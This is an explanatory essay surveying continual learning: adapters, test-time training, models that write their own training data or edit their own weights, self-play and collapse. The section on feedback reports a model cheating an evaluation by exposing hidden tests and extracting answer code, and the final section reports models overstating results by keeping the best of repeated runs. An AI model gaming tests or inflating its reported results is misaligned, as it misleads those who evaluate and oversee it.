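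An adapter is a file, so it can last for years, but while it is attached it can interfere with what the model learned in training. In one test, Charakorn and colleagues replaced the passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", so the model had to answer from its earlier training. It scored 0.20 with that sentence in its context and 0.10 with an adapter made from the sentence. An adapter made from a book chapter lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.13. The hypernetwork that made the adapters had trained only on questions about the document, so it may have learned to treat every question as if it were about the document. Adding unrelated questions to its training might help, but the researchers haven't tested this.

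The method splits a long document into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, makes an adapter for each and joins the adapters. The frozen model reads every chunk in its original state, so what it learns from chapter 1 doesn't help it understand chapter 10. A developer could attach the first adapter before the model reads the next chapter, which would test Byrnes's argument about new concepts more directly.

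Cartridges, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, store a document as a trained KV cache. Training adjusts a short block of keys and values until the model answers questions about the document as if it had read the whole text. Later sessions can load the same block, but training is slow, so it makes most sense for documents that many sessions will use. Behrouz and colleagues note that Cartridges have sometimes outperformed putting the original text in the context, but they did poorly in the comparison of eight methods on a small model.

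### A controller that decides when to learn

In all these designs, people decide in advance what triggers an update. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose that the system decide for itself. They point out that engineers now choose a model's data, decide when to switch from predicting text to reinforcement learning, and judge the results. Their proposed system has three parts. System A learns by observing and builds a model that predicts what will happen. System B learns by acting and seeing which actions earn rewards. System M controls which of them learns, and from what.

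System M receives simple signals, such as how uncertain the other systems are or how large their prediction errors have been, rather than the raw data. It uses these signals to connect the other systems to each other, to the outside world or to a memory of past events. Suppose the imaginary billing agent predicts an invoice total and is wrong by a factor of 100. System M could have System A read the database's documentation, or have System B try a test invoice. Later, while the agent was idle, System M could replay the episode from memory for both systems to learn from.

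The two kinds of learning would also help each other. Trial and error alone takes a huge number of attempts, and a good predictive model learned from observation can reduce that number. Acting can in turn provide evidence to tell causes from coincidences, which is hard to do by observation alone.

System M's rules would stay fixed throughout the system's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would set those rules and the starting weights of A and B. It would run a whole simulated life, score the result, adjust the settings and start again. Dupoux and colleagues expect this to take millions of lives. If each life took one hour on one chip, a million would take about 114 years of chip time, and a life long enough for the system to learn much would probably take far longer.

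The proposal's main contribution is to treat the choice of what to learn as a separate part of the design. Researchers have built pieces of it before, such as game-playing programs that replay surprising experiences more often, but nobody has combined them in one system. The paper has no experiments, and its proponents call it a blueprint. They suggest testing a finished system by comparing how many attempts it and a person need to learn a new video game. They think fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away, but give no calculation to support this estimate.

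Even if it worked, such a system couldn't improve its controller, System M, while running. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed controller could still support new ways of learning, such as learning from a teacher, just as people learn how to study at school. People would also still write the simulated environments and the score that the outer process optimizes, so the system's ability to learn would result from their design.

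### What lasting, general learning would require

For a deployed model to keep gaining general abilities as the imaginary System B did, its architecture would have to do five things:

- **Persistence.** What the model learns has to last into later sessions.
- **Capacity.** There has to be room for years of experience.
- **Protection.** New learning must not destroy old abilities.
- **Distant credit.** If a database change on Monday breaks an invoice on Friday, something has to connect the two.
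- **Choice.** The system has to pick out what is worth learning.

| Design | Persistence | Capacity | Protection | Distant credit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | No, resets for each document | Fixed, loses details | Partly, some layers have a part that never changes | Only within a document, during initial training | No, learns from all text |
| Titans | Not shown across sessions | Fixed | Partly, memory is separate | No | Partly, by surprise |
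| Hope | Possible, but untested over long use | Fixed, spread over several speeds | Partly, slow blocks keep older material | No | Partly, sets its own step sizes |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Yes, as a file | Grows with the document | Only by removing the adapter | No | No, a person picks the document |
| Cartridges | Yes, as a file | Small block for each document | Yes, weights stay fixed | No | No, a person picks the document |
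| Systems A, B and M | Planned | Not specified | Planned, through replay | Planned, through rewards | Planned, through System M |

No working design meets all five requirements, and the biggest gap is distant credit, or learning from results that arrive long after the actions that caused them. The working designs learn by predicting text or matching answers about it. If a change made on Monday broke an invoice on Friday, they would learn to predict the text about the broken invoice, but not to handle the change differently next time. Reinforcement learning can provide this kind of credit, but it usually gives distant results less weight. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight.

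Researchers also disagree about whether any of this is continual learning or just a longer memory. Tandon and colleagues describe reading a long text as a continual learning problem, because people learn from their experiences without separating training from use. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears with the context. Byrnes is stricter still and requires permanent changes that build on one another over a very long series of steps.

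TTT-E2E predicts long books well but is very bad at finding a hidden number, which is the best evidence that it does more than memorise. It must be keeping something more general than the exact words, such as the style or the plot. But books rarely show someone failing at a task and then doing better, so training on them gives a model little practice at learning from its own mistakes. Hope's two-language test is closer to continual learning because the second task could have erased what the model learned from the first, though the test has only two tasks.

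The tests were also short compared with the time a deployed agent might work. The longest text in the TTT-E2E experiments was 128,000 tokens, which an agent that processes a million tokens a day would get through in about three hours. The same agent would take ten days to process the 10 million tokens in Hope's test.

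## Models that change their own weights

In the working designs described so far, people set the rule that changes the weights. In some other systems, a language model determines the change by writing its own training data or editing the weights directly.

### Writing its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL. To train on something new, the model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training text, settings such as the step size, or both. Ordinary gradient training then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights.

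SEAL has two loops. The inner loop makes one update:

1. The model reads a passage.
2. It writes a self-edit, such as a list of things that follow from the passage.
3. A program trains a LoRA adapter on that text.
4. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

If the passage says that a bridge became the world's longest in 1932 and lost the record in 1981, the self-edit might add that it held the record for 49 years. Training on this sentence prepares the model for a question about how long the record lasted, which the passage doesn't state directly.

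The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several self-edits for the same passage, the program tries each one, and the model then trains on those that led to good answers. The reward depends on how well the updated model performs, so the model learns which kinds of text are useful to train on.

Before training on passages from a standard reading test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of questions about them correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

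The other test used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. Each self-edit specified how to make extra examples and which training settings to use. A Llama model with 1 billion weights solved none of the puzzles from its context alone. Its self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. There were only eight test puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings. The outer loop trained the model to find those settings. Learning new tasks better because of earlier ones is one sign of general improvement, and this result shows a narrow version of it.

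SEAL didn't solve catastrophic forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages, its scores on earlier passages fell as it made more self-edits. The reward counted only the current passage, so it didn't favor self-edits that preserved existing knowledge.

### Astra edits a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post about what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and writes a network's weights without gradient training. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba that reasons in writing before it answers.

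The small model often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers hit that limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python and run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that the successful session took about 20 hours.

Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out the exact form of the edit by comparing the published weights before and after. Each unit in the affected layers has a column of 1,024 weights that determines what it adds to the hidden state. Astra changed 64 columns in each of two layers, which makes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. If W contains those columns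 and u is the direction, with length one, the edit is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and u is (1, 0). The edit then changes a column of (0.3, 0.8) to (−1.5, 0.8), multiplying the part along u by −5 and leaving the rest unchanged. The 64 units add about 1.5 times as much along u when the model is looping as when it finishes normally, so the edit has the most effect during loops.

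IT之家 reported the following results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. The best edit raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that this kind of editing can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has but can't necessarily create missing ones.

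### Writing a network from scratch

Astra also wrote whole networks, which looks more like creating an ability. In a single reply, without tools, it wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that played a simple version of Breakout and scored 517. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports three repeats at the Alan Turing Institute, with scores of 514, 550 and 307. New networks Astra wrote for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game did equally well, so it wasn't copying a network from memory.

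The networks were ordinary programs in another form. The original network had only 815 nonzero weights, and most of its units worked like on/off switches. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated a Breakout network back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Recognising handwritten digits doesn't reduce to a few rules in the same way. Astra's networks for this task averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%.

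Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested also scored higher with a Python program than with a network. A model that put such a program into its own weights might run it more conveniently, but it could have saved the program as a tool instead.

### The model as its own editor

Astra is far larger than the models it edited. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the chance to edit itself. They asked it to get better at competition mathematics and began each session by showing it how it had done on 256 practice problems. On each turn it could do one of three things:

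- Run Python code that reads or replaces its weights.
- Answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
- Read its hidden states on texts of its choice.

The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, with many problems in each run, and could run code up to 200 times. The researchers blocked gradients and training. They also blocked changes to the first and last parts of the network and edits that only multiplied a whole set of weights by one number, because these would act like a change in how randomly the model picks tokens. The weights the model used to reason stayed fixed during the session, and its edits affected only the test runs.

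The most useful tool was a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. If the edited model gets two of four answers right on a problem and the original gets one, that problem counts as +0.25. The test averages these differences over all problems and reports how uncertain the average is.

In an early session the model noticed that 96% of its finished answers were correct but 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens. It compared its hidden states on the two kinds of answer and first edited the late layers, where they differed most. Those edits mostly made it worse. It then moved to layer 8 and removed 5% of a direction from two matrices:

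W′ = W − 0.05uuᵀW

This has the same form as Astra's edit but is much gentler. It raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is barely significant.

The researchers then made the sessions stricter. They set aside practice problems that the model could neither read nor use, and tested any edit it wanted to keep on 256 of them. After seeing the result, the model chose whether to submit the edit. They ran eight such sessions of up to three hours each, and tested the submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had used:

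| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Decision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | Submit | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reverse a direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | Submit | 61.3% |
| 3 | None kept | | Withdraw | |
| 4 | None kept | | Withdraw | |
| 5 | Change the rate of fading in layer 62 | 0.2 points | Withdraw | |
| 6 | Change the rate of fading in 9 layers | 0.2 points | Withdraw | |
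| 7 | None kept | | Withdraw | |
| 8 | Raise the timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | Submit | 63.8% |

The best edit gained 6.6 points over the original model's 57.2%, a clear improvement with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points. Session 2's gain of 4.0 points is also clear, but session 1's could easily be due to chance. In three of the five withdrawals, the model had already rejected every edit it tried, and in the other two it dropped its edit after the final check. Withdrawing was sensible because a gain of 0.2 points was well within the check's margin of error.

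Session 8's edit raised a setting that affects layers with a fading memory of earlier tokens, like those in Kimi Linear. The model's written explanation was that a higher setting makes old contents fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edited model solved one problem on which the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

### Eight separate attempts

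Fan and colleagues' eight sessions all started from the original weights. Session 8 didn't use session 2's edit or learn from it, and its final gain is measured against the original model. In their chart, however, Fan and colleagues present the sessions as a series in which accuracy only rises, from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%, with each submitted edit replacing the previous one.

The rising line depends on the order of the sessions. Three different results can come in six orders, only one of which rises throughout. If session 8 had come first and session 1 second, the same rule would have replaced a model at 63.8% with one at 57.8%. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a good edit to itself, but not that one edit makes the next easier to find, or even that the three edits would work together.

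The check may also be too weak to guide a real series. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the final test. One reason may be that the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final test allowed 16,384.

Syed added a second edit, found by gradient training, to Astra's edit of the small Qwen model. At full strength, the second edit lowered the MATH-500 score from 52.1% to 49.7%, but at half strength it raised the score to 62.2%. This is some evidence that edits can build on one another, though in this case a person had to find the right strength.

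### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether a useful edit exists, so Fan and colleagues also gave the 27B model a copy of itself with a known fault. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved no problems. The researchers told the model only that some values were corrupted.

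The model first searched the wrong layers. It then compared the largest weight with the median size in each matrix it checked. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped every weight above 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged. Accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

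Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55.0%. Changing only the other 19 matrices repaired almost nothing, and the copy solved one problem out of 200. The model had found the fault but undid much of its repair by also changing healthy matrices.

The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, against 84.3% for the undamaged model. Greatly reducing the noise was enough for the rest of the network to work again. The repaired rows barely resembled the originals, so the improvement doesn't show that the model rebuilt any lost knowledge.

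An undamaged copy did all the reasoning, so the damaged model did not repair itself. It probably couldn't have, since it couldn't solve a single problem. The clean weights were on the same computer and access to them wasn't blocked, but Fan and colleagues checked all 573 pieces of code from the sessions under the first set of rules and found that none had opened the clean weights.

### What the smaller models did

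The researchers gave the same tasks to models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The 2B model made no edit. About 90% of its code failed, and its output described it as a text model with no weights it could change. The 4B model added random noise and changed whole parts of its layers by guesswork. In 17 paired tests, its edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40% to 50%. It still kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any damage. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

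None of the three models repaired its damaged copy. The 9B model once printed a list in which the damaged matrix clearly stood out, but did not identify it.

The 27B model differed from the smaller models mostly in that it measured before editing and dropped changes that failed. Fan and colleagues say the ability emerges with scale, which is plausible, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. The 27B model also withdrew its edit when given the same token limit as the smaller models. It submitted its successful edits in sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

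### Stopping loops with 140 weights

One control for Astra's edit is to change equally few weights by ordinary training. Syed did this with the same small Qwen model. He collected correct answers the model had written with its reasoning mode turned off, rewrote them as short pieces of reasoning, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Training took minutes on one chip, and 50 examples were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, but training 139,750 random ones worked about as well as training carefully chosen ones. An edit as large as Astra's therefore doesn't need carefully chosen weights to stop the loops, at least when training sets their values.

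Syed didn't test the 140-weight edit with Astra's longer limit of 32,768 tokens. He did test the one with 1,398 weights, along with a combination of Astra's edit and his largest edit at half strength:

| Edit | Answers finished | Correct when finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Gradient, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Combined | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

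Astra's edit lets the model reason for longer, so it works best when the token limit is high. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 6.7%, while the gradient edit scored 39.5%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning, while his gradient edit makes the model stop when it is done. The answers the model finished with Astra's edit were more accurate, but this could also be because it finished mainly the easier problems.

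The unedited model also scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode turned off. Most of the increase from 7.9% to 48.1% could therefore have come from changing that setting. With reasoning off, the gradient edits left the score about the same, and Astra's edit gave 37.2%, so neither added mathematical skill that shows up in that mode. The gradient edit also didn't help with code.

Much of the gradient edit amounted to adding the same numbers to the hidden state at every step. Syed tested this by adding three fixed lists of numbers to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers. This raised its score on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8%. The lists were the same for every problem, so they couldn't have contained the solution to any particular one.

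### Understanding, search and fixed recipes

A model could find a useful edit without understanding the weights, by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises this concern about reports of weight editing, and argues for testing models without letting them run code or the network. It also points out that in the original game-reading experiment, the prompt included labels for what each input represented, and the first layer's weights matched positions on the board.

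Goworek and colleagues found similar limits. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game for all 12 sets of weights they saw but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were reading information from the weights. On three new games, Astra worked out where objects were but mostly missed the rules.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks that involve reading, fixing and writing weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1. Leading agents could read small networks and write working game players, but couldn't reliably patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. A model that edits itself but can't recognise an impossible repair may keep trying until something passes by luck.

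The 27B model seems to have combined understanding and search in its sessions. It used measurements to choose where to look, which is much better than adding noise, but its first ideas were usually wrong and it relied on tests for much of the selection. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, gave another reason for caution. He thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier human experiments of the same kind.

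If the successful edits follow known patterns, a fixed program might find them too. Yao (2026) built one in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* that measures a network, picks a fix from a short list, tests it and undoes it if it doesn't help. It chose the right kind of fix 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a 27B language model with the same tools. A language model seems unnecessary for these structured repairs once somebody has written the list of fixes.

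But that list includes capping unusually large weights and adjusting the timing setting, two fixes that the 27B model had already found without such a list. A language model may be most useful for problems that nobody has yet written a standard procedure for.

### Released abilities and new ones

As with frozen-weight systems, one way to tell a released ability from a new one is to ask how much information a fresh copy would need to match the changed model. The only change in Session 8 was to raise one kind of setting by 0.5 in 48 layers. That instruction fits in a sentence and contains no mathematics, so the skill must come from the weights that the edit did not change.

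The results fit this explanation. Session 8's edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Session 2's edit reduced that share by 4.8 points, and accuracy rose by 4.0. A higher token limit would probably correct some of the same answers, since only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, but it would use more tokens on every long answer. The edit is still a real and lasting improvement. It makes better use of the model's mathematical ability, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold made better use of a model's coding ability.

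Other edits can add a specific skill. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), four leading models edited weaker ones so that the weaker models could do a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's hidden state, then wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models matched both in-context learning and ordinary training on six tasks, but did worse when the wording changed. Only the strongest editor did about as well when it was given only the original examples. Dherin and colleagues' formula similarly replaces context with a weight change, for a single token. Like self-distillation, these edits make an ability permanent after the examples have already brought it out.

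Yao also proves a limit on what an edit to one layer can do while everything before it stays fixed. The layer can only add up its inputs in new proportions. Suppose it receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best it can do is output 0.5 every time. If an earlier layer also supplied the product ab, the answer would be easy:

a + b − 2ab

An edit to a single layer can use only features that the network already computes. Editing several layers could in principle add a missing feature, but the editor would have to design the feature and work out how the layers should compute it together. Gradient training does this automatically from many examples, but no self-edit so far has clearly done it.

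SEAL has more room to add new abilities because it trains the model on whatever text the model writes. But the new facts it taught came from outside the model, and the ARC puzzles used were ones the model could already learn with good settings. A stronger test of either approach would use problems that the original model never solves, even with many attempts and a generous token limit. It would also start each session from the previous session's weights, as Fan and colleagues suggest for future work. It would test other subjects along the way, since they tested the 27B model's edits to its own undamaged weights only on mathematics.

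## Where the feedback for further improvement would come from

Safe weight updates would let a model keep what it learns, but it would still need a way to check whether each change made it better or worse. Fan and colleagues' 27B model could do this because its practice problems came with correct answers. To keep improving for years, a model would need such feedback the whole time, including on problems that nobody has solved yet.

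### Verifiers, the world, people and the model itself

Suppose the imaginary billing agent rewrites the code that calculates late fees. The firm's test suite is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether the code is correct. The agent can run it as often as it likes and get a result in seconds, but the tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A capable model may also find it easier to trick the verifier than to do the task, and training on scores earned that way would reward cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

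Feedback can also come from the world, when customers pay the new fees or complain about them. A model can't easily game whether customers pay their invoices, but this feedback may arrive weeks later, and customers may not pay for reasons unrelated to the code. Noise of this kind made models trained with GRPO worse at predicting share prices.

People can judge things that no test covers, such as whether code will be easy to maintain, but their time is scarce and they may be biased. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers reviewed agents' attempts at the same research questions and rejected both. They knew that an AI had written the papers they rejected, and they may have preferred their own approach.

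The model's own judgement is the easiest feedback to get, but a model may miss its own mistakes when it reviews its work. When agents in the same study reviewed their own drafts, they mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools. Their reviews found many of the flaws that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so poor judgement was only part of the problem.

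### Training on one's own output

A model can also train on everything it writes, without a judge. This tends to cause model collapse, in which variety gradually disappears. Suppose a model explains late fees in two equally good ways, A and B, and uses each half the time. It writes ten explanations, and the next version copies their proportions. If seven of the ten happen to be A, the next version uses A 70% of the time, and its own ten explanations may favor A even more. Later versions stop using B permanently once a batch contains no examples of it.

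One measure of variety is the chance that two explanations from the same model differ, which starts at 0.5. With n examples per round, each round multiplies it by 1 − 1/n on average, or 0.9 here. The result is very different if each version trains on all the examples so far, including the original ten:

| Rounds | Variety, latest ten examples only | Variety, all examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
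| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.47 |

In the last column, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so round k multiplies variety by 1 − 1/(n(k + 1)²). The total loss never exceeds 7%, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024 with real language models. Successive models got worse when each one's output replaced the original text, but not when the researchers kept that text and added the output to it.

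Keeping the original data prevents a loss but adds nothing new. A better explanation, C, will become common in the model's output only if the model happens to write it and something identifies it as better.

### Self-play with a checker

AlphaZero trained on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of chess or Go determined who had won. Those rules fit on a few pages and contain no strategy, yet they provided enough feedback for superhuman play. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent got harder to beat as it improved.

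Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to reasoning, with short Python programs in place of a board game. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the missing part:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output.
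- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction.** Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Suppose the program reverses a list and adds up the first two numbers. For the input [1, 4, 6], the solver should predict 10. If it is given the output 10 instead, any list whose last two numbers add up to 10 is a correct answer. Python runs the program to check the solver's answer. It also screens out programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs.

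If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75 when two attempts succeed and 0.125 when seven do. The proposer earns nothing for a task the solver always or never gets right, because the solver would learn little from such a task. The process began with a single example, a program that returned its input unchanged.

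| Model | Coding: before | After | Mathematics: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The gains in mathematics are the most interesting because the models practised only on code, and a general ability should carry over to subjects a model has not practised. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. But the 7B model probably had much of its mathematical ability before self-play. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0 on the same mathematics tests, so self-play brought the coding version to about the level that ordinary training reaches. On tasks like those they had practised, the 7B and 14B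 models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model seemed to have levelled off.

Later work is less encouraging about longer runs. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, estimated how much a model could learn from the tasks in each round. Their estimate is roughly

sum over all tokens of (loss when first seen − loss after training)

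Random text scores near zero because training doesn't help to predict it, and trivial tasks score near zero because the loss is low from the start. In self-play with Absolute Zero's task types, the score swung up and down instead of rising. The solver got worse and the proposer's tasks fell into a few patterns. These were small experiments with a new measure that few others have tested.

Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop is limited by what its weights already contain. This doesn't rule out large gains, because a model can know something without being able to use it. For example, a proposer can multiply 17 by 23 and ask a solver for the factors of 391, which is harder than the multiplication. But such exercises eventually run out, so Liu and colleagues want systems to seek outside information suited to what they can currently learn. *INFUSER* (2026) has one model write questions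 from documents for another to solve. It rewards a question if training on it would move the solver's weights in a direction that also helps on a separate set of problems. Both models kept improving during training, though that separate set defined what counted as improvement.

### Answers by majority vote

Python can't check most kinds of reasoning. R-Zero, a self-play method for mathematics, instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times, training makes 12 more likely even if the right answer is 15.

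Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. Its average mathematics score rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by round three, then fell to about 34.6%. One cause was invalid questions, which contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse. To find moderately difficult problems, it keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, but answers to an invalid question can also disagree. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid.

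The questions also became repetitive. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from round five, and R-Zero didn't detect this because it compared wording instead of mathematical content. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the same weakness and adds that methods often check for repetition only within the current batch, so a model can repeat questions from earlier rounds.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and compares each new question with eight others. The new question's chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, where p is the fraction of other questions that are of the same type, so it falls from 43% when p is 10% to 6% when p is 30%. After ten rounds, the model trained with R-Quest scored 5.75 points higher than at the start, while the one trained with R-Zero scored 11.57 points lower.

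This fixes the collapse, but it isn't good evidence for unlimited self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions. Almost all of the gain also came in the first five of the ten rounds, where the best score was 51.6%, compared with 51.9% after the tenth.

### Whether a closed system could teach itself new concepts

Byrnes goes further than the claim that such training levels off, saying that a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights, and that open-ended self-distillation won't work. This is separate from his argument about frozen models, because self-distillation changes the weights. He didn't defend the claim at length and said that time would tell.

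One commenter holds nearly the opposite view. They had long argued that in-context learning without weight updates would not be enough, but found that this belief had made their predictions worse. They now lean towards betting that minor changes will be enough, such as slightly cleverer fine-tuning from time to time or distillation of a model's own reasoning.

R-Zero's collapse fits Byrnes's claim, but it happened in a small model and had causes that researchers could find and largely fix. Absolute Zero partly supports the commenter, because a model trained useful skills into its own weights using tasks it had made up. But working out the input to a short program isn't a new concept. The self-distillation experiments taught lasting skills and facts, but from examples that people or a stronger model had supplied. None of these experiments tested whether a model could invent an idea, train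 on it and then use it to invent another.

Mathematics is the most likely place for such a test. When another commenter pointed to a new theorem-proving system, Byrnes objected that it relied on the proof checker Lean to decide which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. The objection is fair, but it narrows his claim considerably. Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so the model would still have to work out what to try. If a model built a new theory with Lean as its only outside help, and trained itself on each part before attempting the next, most people would say it had taught itself new concepts.

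Lean doesn't measure whether a definition is useful, but a system could use proof length as a rough guide. If a definition takes 200 lines to set up and saves 30 lines in each of 20 later proofs, it saves 400 lines overall. The same approach might work for computer code. In law or history, people can argue for decades over whether a concept is useful, so a closed system would have much less feedback to learn from.

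### Asking models to invent a learning method

A model might get past these plateaus by inventing a better way to learn. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

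On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A system that changed its own weights this way would treat lucky results as improvements.

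Newer models already knew about SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that ideas are hard to carry out as well as to come up with. But this was only one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

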